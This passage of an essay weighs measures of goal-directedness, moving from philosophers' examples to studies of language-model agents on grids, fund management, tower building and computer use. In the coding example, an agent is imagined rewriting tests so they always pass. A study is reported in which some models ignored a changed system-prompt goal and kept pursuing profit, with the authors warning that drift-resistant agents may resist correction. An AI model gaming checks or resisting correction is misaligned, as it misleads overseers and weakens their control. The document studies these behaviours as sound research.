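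A system can also pass without having a goal. Suppose someone dams a stream and cuts a notch near one end of the dam, well above the stream bed. The water rises until it reaches the notch, then flows through and continues downhill. If the notch is at the other end, the water leaves there instead. The stream moves away from its apparent goal but always reaches it, wherever the notch is. Yet Bedau lists water flowing downhill among the things that are not goal-directed, and most people would agree.

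A defender of the test could reply that the stream does not search, because incoming water fills the available space until some of it escapes. This distinguishes the stream from Romeo, but it is a claim about how the water gets through. The defender would no longer be relying only on whether a system reaches its goal by another route.

### Four verdicts on the same result

Suppose the marble stays in its cup and the person walks round the glass wall.

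- Nagel would count the person's detour as plasticity, but he would exclude the marble because its variables are not independent, not because it failed to get out.
- McShea would say that both have a goal, the marble only barely, and would explain the person's success by the many levels of guidance inside her.
- Heylighen could say that the cup gave the marble a new attractor, but he would deny that it had a goal in either place because it does not run on a continuing supply of energy.
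- Bedau would want to know what benefits from reaching the goal, and would not treat success or failure as decisive.

These four could agree on the marble's path, its energy and the absence of any benefit, and still disagree about whether it has a goal, because they define "goal" differently. Measuring the marble further would not settle this. Evidence can help only indirectly, for example by showing that one definition groups together systems that have more in common than those grouped by another.

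Other disagreements are about facts, such as whether bacteria grow better after reaching the sugar, or how far a system can stray and still return. The full limits of recovery may be hard to find. The grid has too many possible states for Cool and colleagues to map the whole basin of even one Lenia creature, so they tested one kind of disturbance at a time.

McShea's claim that guidance always comes from outside can also be tested, and some detour experiments already bear on it. In one, an octopus sees food behind a barrier, then enters an opaque corridor with two exits, only one of which leads to the food. Octopuses chose correctly in about 75% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Jumping spiders often choose the correct route to a goal they can no longer see. Both results suggest that something inside the animal keeps it on course while the goal is hidden. McShea could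 appeal to gaps in the field or to a field inside the brain, but he would then need to say what result would count against his claim.

Experiments also need to rule out a simpler explanation, that the spider reaches the goal without any record of its position. Researchers gave robots a similar task, first used with chicks, in which the robot had to turn its back on the goal and choose among four compartments, two of which led there. Of 24 robots, 22 chose correctly, although none had a map or any other record of where the goal was. They relied on sensor feedback and the layout of the walls. To test whether a spider does the same, an experimenter could change the layout along the way once the goal was out of sight, while leaving the correct route where it was.

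## What follows for judging goal-directedness in AI systems

Lee and McShea proposed using their measures to compare successive generations of floor-sweeping robots. A manufacturer could test whether its new robot heads for the charging dock more reliably than the old one by starting both from the same places in the same room, pushing each off course equally often and recording their positions every second. The dock is a fixed place and both robots stop when they reach it, so P and Q would give a fair comparison. The measures would suit sweeping less well, because a robot that has to cover the whole floor isn't approaching any one place.

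Most of the AI systems that researchers now want to judge are software agents and don't move around a room. They are built on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. The user gives the agent a written instruction, or prompt. The agent takes an action, such as editing a file, then reads the result and chooses its next action.

### What P and Q need from a software agent

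To calculate P and Q for such an agent, an observer has to name a goal, define a distance to it, estimate how often a random move would reduce that distance, and watch many runs. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may take different paths from the same start, but runs are easy to collect because the observer can restart it as often as necessary. The goal usually comes from the prompt, although the agent may be pursuing something else. Defining the distance and estimating the chance baseline are harder.

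Suppose an agent has to repair a faulty program, and the observer measures distance by the number of tests the program fails. Each move is one edit, after which the tests run again. The agent makes one run from each of three faulty versions.

| Failing tests at the start | Failing tests after each edit | Good moves | All moves | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2, 1, 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 4, 6, 3, 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
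| 6 | 6, 2, 5, 5, 0 | 2 | 5 | 12 |

Half the moves are good. If an edit picked at random from a list of plausible ones reduces the number of failing tests 10 per cent of the time, R is 0.1 and:

P = (0.5 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1) = 0.44

For Q, the slope from zero is:

S = (2 × 2 + 4 × 8 + 6 × 12) / (2² + 4² + 6²) = 108 / 56 = 1.93, so Q = 0.52

Suppose a programmer reads the edits and finds that each one repaired a fault. The three versions had 3, 4 and 5 faults. Some repairs left the number of failing tests unchanged because another fault still made the same tests fail. Others raised it because two faults had been cancelling each other out. If the observer measures distance by the number of remaining faults, all twelve moves are good and every path is as short as possible, so P and Q are both 1.

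The error can also run the other way. Suppose an agent rewrites the tests so that they always pass, going from six failing tests to none in one move. If distance means the number of failing tests, the agent scores 1 on both measures, even though it has repaired nothing. In the hormone example, changing the scale altered Q while the goal stayed the same. Here the two distances correspond to different goals, passing the tests and repairing the program. To find out which goal the agent is pursuing, an observer has to look for cases where it can achieve one without the other.

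P also depends on the baseline, meaning how the random mover chooses its edits. If the mover types characters at random, it will almost never fix anything, so R is about 0 and P is 0.5. If it picks from a list in which 30 per cent of the edits help, P drops to 0.29. Neither baseline is the correct one, so a value of P for a coding agent means little unless the observer also reports the baseline.

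### A language model on a grid

A grid avoids most of these choices. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, to reach a goal square on grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15. The model read a text version of the whole grid and moved up, down, left or right, one square at a time. The researchers recorded the share of moves that lay on a shortest path. Each such move reduces the distance to the goal through open squares by one, so this share equals G/N.

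On grids without walls, every move was good, so P is 1. In mazes without loops, 66.6 per cent were good. From any square in such a maze, exactly one of the four directions leads closer to the goal, so R is 0.25 and P is (0.666 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.55. The model and its instructions were the same in both cases, so the lower score is better evidence that mazes are hard for this model than that it was less goal-directed in them.

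Q would be misleading here. Arghal and colleagues capped each run at 1.5 times the length of the shortest path, to filter out runs in which the model was stuck moving back and forth. Q therefore couldn't fall below 0.67 for any completed path, however badly the model navigated.

They also tested something closer to Nagel's plasticity. They reflected and rotated the grids and swapped the start with the goal, none of which changes the difficulty, and the model did about equally well each time. An unneeded key affected it more than these changes did. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always collected the key and reached the goal. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were toward the key.

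To find out why the model went wrong in the ordinary grids, they trained a small separate network, called a probe, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. They conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

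That is plausible, but the percentage needs to be compared with what would be expected by chance. Two of the four directions are often right on an open grid, so a wrong move may easily be right by chance on a slightly different grid. About 87 per cent of the model's moves were right on the real grid, but only 82.5 per cent were right on the reconstructed one, so the reconstruction must have missed some of the information the model was using. Perhaps, as Arghal and colleagues suggest, this is because it placed the agent and the goal on single squares when the model's own information was vaguer.

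### How well a goal predicts behaviour

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, worried about the meaning of "goal" before they had measures for it. In 2020 Alex Flint defined an optimising system as one that tends to move toward a small set of target states from a much larger set of starting states, despite disturbances. This definition combines persistence and plasticity, but it also counts the marble as an optimising system. Rohin Shah had already raised a different difficulty with utility functions, which give each outcome a number for how desirable it is. One can describe any behaviour as maximising some utility function by giving the highest number to whatever the system actually did.

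One answer is to ask how much a proposed goal helps to predict behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, take this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so is useful for predicting it. Their measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a single choice between n options, it is:

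MEG = the highest value, over all β, of the average of [log p(action) − log(1/n)]

Here p(action) is the probability that an imaginary agent with the proposed goal would take the action that the real system took. β sets how competent the imaginary agent is. At 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β increases it chooses the best option more reliably. For each level of success, MacDermott and colleagues use the most random ("maximum entropy") behaviour that achieves it, so that the prediction depends only on the goal and the competence. Subtracting log(1/n) removes what a blind guess would have achieved.

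Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end. The outcome is worth +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose it goes toward the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The imaginary agent that predicts this best also goes there 80 per cent of the time, and its β is log 2. Using natural logarithms:

MEG = 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 − log 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

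A mouse that always goes toward the cheese has a maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) of 0.69, one that does so 80 per cent of the time has a MEG of 0.19, and one that chooses at random has a MEG of 0. On Lee and McShea's measure, P, the same mice score 1, 0.6 and 0, so both measures rank them in the same order. The measures differ for a mouse that goes away from the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Its P is −0.6, but its MEG is still 0.19, because the cheese's position predicts its behaviour just as well. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could give such scores a minus sign. The unsigned version seems better for a rabbit fleeing a fox, though, since fleeing is goal-directed even though the rabbit's P toward the fox is negative.

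MEG has two other advantages over P. It needs only a value for each outcome, not a distance, and it works even when the goal is unknown, by searching many utility functions for the one that best predicts the agent's behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG with known and unknown goals on a small grid with a cliff along one side. As they enlarged the goal from one square to four, the score for the known goal fell, because success became easier and so was weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. The score for an unknown goal stayed high because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, and the search found a narrower goal that predicted this well.

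The scores depend heavily on which variables the observer includes. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that any system without randomness gets the maximum score for goal-directedness toward its own actions if the observer allows complicated enough goals. Measuring how strongly a language model is directed at the text it writes would therefore tell us little. The maximum score also grows with the number of decisions. Ten two-way choices allow a score of up to 6.9, so comparisons between agents should use the same task. The measure also doesn't solve the equilibrium problem, because an observer can predict the marble's movements very well by assuming that it is seeking the lowest point.

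### How fully a model uses its abilities

A model that fails at a task may be incapable of it or may not have tried very hard, and neither P nor MEG distinguishes these. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the tendency to use whatever abilities one has to achieve a given goal:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

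The formula has the same form as P, but it uses the agent's own best possible performance where P uses a perfect agent's. Suppose the task is to build a tall tower from two blocks, and random choices give 15 centimetres on average. A model that could manage 17 centimetres but builds 16.5 scores 0.75. A model that could manage only 16 because it measures blocks badly, and builds 16, scores 1 even though its tower is shorter.

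The hard part of judging goal-directedness is finding out what a model is capable of. Everitt and colleagues split each task into subtasks and tested them separately. In the tower task, the model had to measure blocks with an imprecise ruler and could measure each one any number of times. They first asked it only to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 towers built by an agent that made errors of that size and always picked the two blocks it estimated to be tallest.

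Eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic attempted each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks in March and April 2025. No model was fully goal-directed on the two tasks that required measuring, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and started building anyway.

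Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, though they remained well below what its abilities allowed. All eight models are now well behind the best available, so their scores matter less than the method.

Two of the tests concern persistence. In one, the model had to plan and build two towers of similar height, while the program replaced 20 per cent of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserted an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. No model built the towers perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high for goal-directedness because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. In the other, the model had to build a tower of 15 blocks, but the tower collapsed at a certain height, and the model could then give up or start again. Most of the models that tended to rebuild also scored high on the main tasks, although the Gemini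 models did not fit this pattern.

The method assumes that a model tries its hardest on the subtasks. A model that was equally careless on small and large tasks would seem fully goal-directed but not very able. Everitt and colleagues accept that their method depends on small tasks demanding less goal-directedness than large ones. They found that the models measured more carefully when measuring was the whole task, which supports this assumption but doesn't show that the models were doing their best even then.

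### Keeping to a goal under pressure

Researchers call an agent's gradual departure from its assigned goal "goal drift". Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, introduced a simulation in which an agent manages a fund and has to maximise either its profits or its environmental benefits. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, used it to test newer models. While the agent invests, it receives messages that argue against its goal, such as emails from stakeholders who worry about pollution. The drift at each step is:

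drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in line with the goal − money against it) / total budget

A fund has a drift of 0 if all its money is in line with the goal, and 1 if all its money is against the goal.

The older GPT-4o-mini drifted from the profit goal over 30 steps of pressure, while all the newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed almost no drift. Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted and continue it for 10 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the goal.

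This tests persistence in Nagel's sense better than the first test, because the agent starts off course and has to come back. If a model resists every attempt to push it off course, we may never learn whether it could recover.

A measure of position, such as drift, can also give a different result from P. In a related test, many models put all their new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the wrong ones they had inherited. Suppose an agent inherits 80 units in the wrong stocks and 20 in the right ones, then adds 10 to the right ones at each of 10 steps. Its drift falls from 0.8 to 0.4, so it seems to be only halfway back to the goal. Yet every move reduced the drift, so P is 1. Menon and colleagues count the leftover holdings as drift because the goal in the prompt explicitly covered the whole budget.

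In another experiment, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system prompt, the standing instruction from whoever deploys the model, from profit to low emissions after 15 steps. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, while Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. An observer who measured persistence toward profit would score Qwen and Claude higher, even though they ignored their instructions. Menon and colleagues warn that agents which resist drift might also resist correction, so a high score is not always desirable.

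How firmly an agent holds a goal also depends on what the goal is. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tests three models on three pairs of competing values. The agents readily abandoned instructions that conflicted with security or privacy, but resisted pressure to abandon security or privacy. Violations tended to become more frequent as a run went on. So an agent's persistence score on one goal may be a poor predictor of how it would treat another.

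### Pushing an agent off course

In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard could recover after a disturbance. They collected runs in which an agent had completed a task, and kept those that succeeded every time they replayed the same actions. They then replayed a run partway, made a series of wrong moves, and handed control back to the agent. To check whether it had recovered, they replayed the rest of the original actions from the point the agent had reached. If this completed the task and the screen also matched the earlier one, the agent had returned to its original course.

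Agents that carried on with the task rarely returned to the earlier state. When Bang and colleagues explicitly told an agent to restore that state, the success rate rose more than tenfold. They conclude that the agents had the ability but didn't use it. Everitt and colleagues found the same kind of gap in their measuring tasks. Bang and colleagues' comparison isn't quite even, because the agents told to restore the state also received a description of it.

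The test defines recovery strictly. Suppose two agents open the wrong menu. One closes it and continues as before, while the other reaches the same result through another menu. Only the first passes, because the original actions may no longer work from the second agent's position. But finding another way is plasticity, and Nagel would count both agents as pursuing the goal. The low rate of unprompted recovery is therefore good evidence that agents seldom undo their mistakes, but weaker evidence that they lack persistence.

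Bang and colleagues found a practical reason to want agents that go back to an earlier point in a task. They took tasks that one agent had failed and let it resume partway through the failed run. With only a few retries, this worked better than starting over.

*AgentPerturb* (2026) sets out a more systematic way to disturb agents. It alters one of four sources of information at a time, such as the user's request, by leaving something out, adding a distraction or introducing an error, which makes twelve kinds of disturbance. Each agent's result is the percentage of its undisturbed score that it loses, so a drop from 40 to 30 is a loss of 25 per cent. This is useful for comparing agents, but it measures only the final outcome. An agent that never noticed the disturbance could lose as much as one that noticed and corrected for it.

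### The two signs inside a model

In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) looked for persistence and plasticity in a model's internal activity, citing Nagel as well as Lee and McShea. Their model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, had to write a program with several steps, such as checking a list of words for palindromes. Attention heads are components that carry information from earlier parts of a text to later ones, and they found 122 whose output indicated the next step before the model began to write it.

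To test plasticity, they copied this output while the model was working in one programming language and inserted it while the model was working in another. The model then carried out the copied step in the new language about 87 per cent of the time on average, as judged by another language model that gave credit for partial matches. The same internal state therefore led to the same end by a different sequence of symbols, which is closer to Nagel's alternative routes than Q is.

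By persistence they mean that the internal state lasts while the model carries out the step. It did last, though it faded toward the end. In Nagel's work, persistence means overcoming unexpected obstacles, which they note models of this size don't do reliably. An agent could keep a goal in its internal state the whole time and still fail to return to it after a disturbance.

Sen Sharma and colleagues also try to explain how the state lasts. The model's design doesn't let it carry a state forward indefinitely from word to word, so they suggest that it keeps rereading the goal in the prompt and comparing it with what it has written so far. When they changed what the heads read from the prompt halfway through a step, the model switched to a different step. The proposed mechanism resembles McShea's view of guidance, since the prompt stays available whatever the model has just done. If the agents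 in the fund simulation work similarly, this might help explain why they inherited drift, since they were rereading a long record of someone else's bad decisions along with their instructions.

Plasticity also has an unrelated meaning in the AI literature. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for how far an agent's observations influence its actions, whether or not the actions lead to any goal. A wind-up toy car aimed at a lamp has a Q of 1, but its plasticity in this sense is zero because it observes nothing. A weathervane has a lot of plasticity because it turns with the wind. The opposite quantity, empowerment, is how far an agent's actions influence what it later observes. The paper proves that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and that an agent may have to give up some plasticity to gain empowerment, or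 some empowerment to gain plasticity.

### Persistence, ability and repetition

An agent can do worse because it is too persistent. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports an experiment in which people and models filled nets and could switch to another when a better option appeared. People tended to stay with a net for too long. GPT-5 stayed even longer and filled fewer nets than people as a result, although it chose just as well as they did when it switched. Qwen3 32B was about as persistent as people but also filled fewer nets than they did, possibly because it chose worse after giving one up.

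Repetition can also be mistaken for goal-directedness. Everitt and colleagues considered using the number of times a model measures a block as a sign of goal-directedness, since each further measurement helps less than the one before. But weaker models sometimes got stuck in a loop, repeating the same command, which made them look extremely diligent. Everitt and colleagues reduced the problem by reporting the median number of measurements, which a few long loops don't affect, but the median doesn't show which runs were loops.

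The falling tower test could have the same problem, since a model might rebuild only because it has just been rebuilding. A fairer test would use a distinction from psychology: goal-directed behaviour changes when the outcome loses its value, and habitual behaviour does not. After the second collapse, the experimenter could tell the model that nobody needs the tower any more. A model that was rebuilding for the sake of the tower should stop, while one that was only repeating itself would carry on.

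P offers some protection when an agent repeats an action that achieves nothing. If the agent makes the same useless edit fifty times, its P falls because none of those moves is good. Q offers no protection, because an edit that leaves the number of failing tests unchanged adds nothing to the path length.

### Whether any such measure can be objective

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively, because every score depends on how the observer describes the agent and its goal. Several of their examples alter MacDermott and colleagues' example of a mouse in a maze with cheese. In one, there is no cheese, so a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one wandering about. In another, a stone replaces the mouse. In a third, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way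 it goes.

P handles the stone and the black hole quite well. The stone makes no moves, so there is nothing to count. Every move toward the black hole is good, but so is every random move, so P is undefined, as it was in the corner of Lee and McShea's grid. The missing cheese is harder to handle. Without cheese there is no distance to measure, so P and Q can't be calculated, yet the mouse may still be looking for cheese. This is Scheffler's problem of the cat at an empty mousehole.

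Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is more serious. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, something to eat, or something yellow. All these goals are in the same place, so the mouse's P and Q are the same for each. An experimenter can tell any two apart, for example by putting a yellow sponge in one corner and white cheese in another. But someone can always propose a finer distinction, and no finite set of experiments will rule out every alternative.

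Rajcic and Søgaard also tested whether a system's goal can be identified by looking inside it. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple sorting tasks, and then trained a probe to identify a network's task from its connection strengths. The probe did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that a network doesn't store its goal in any recognisable form, because many different sets of connection strengths can produce the same behaviour.

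This is weak support for their conclusion. Rajcic and Søgaard admit that the fault may lie with the probe, and it is debatable whether a network that sorts points into two groups has a goal. The probe also read only the fixed connection strengths. Arghal and colleagues and Sen Sharma and colleagues both read a model's activity while it worked on a task, and both recovered useful information about what it would do next. One could probably have identified each network's task by giving it a few points from both tasks and checking which task it did well on.

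The claim about description is harder to dismiss, and it applies to P and Q as much as to MEG, since someone has to choose the goal, the distance and the baseline. But once someone has made those choices, the resulting value is a matter of fact. A passenger walking down a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, and anyone can check both. Likewise, the coding agent's P of 0.44 is a fact about its edits relative to the failing tests and the chosen baseline. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves allow that such measures may have practical value, as long as researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings.

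A measure of this kind would be justified if it predicted behaviour that the observer had not yet seen. The evidence so far is mixed. Everitt and colleagues found that their models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, so a model's score on one was some guide to its scores on the others. Menon and colleagues repeated their inherited-drift test in a simulated hospital emergency room, where the agent had to rank patients. Most of the models that had failed to recover in the fund recovered there, so their fund results were a poor guide to their behaviour in the hospital.
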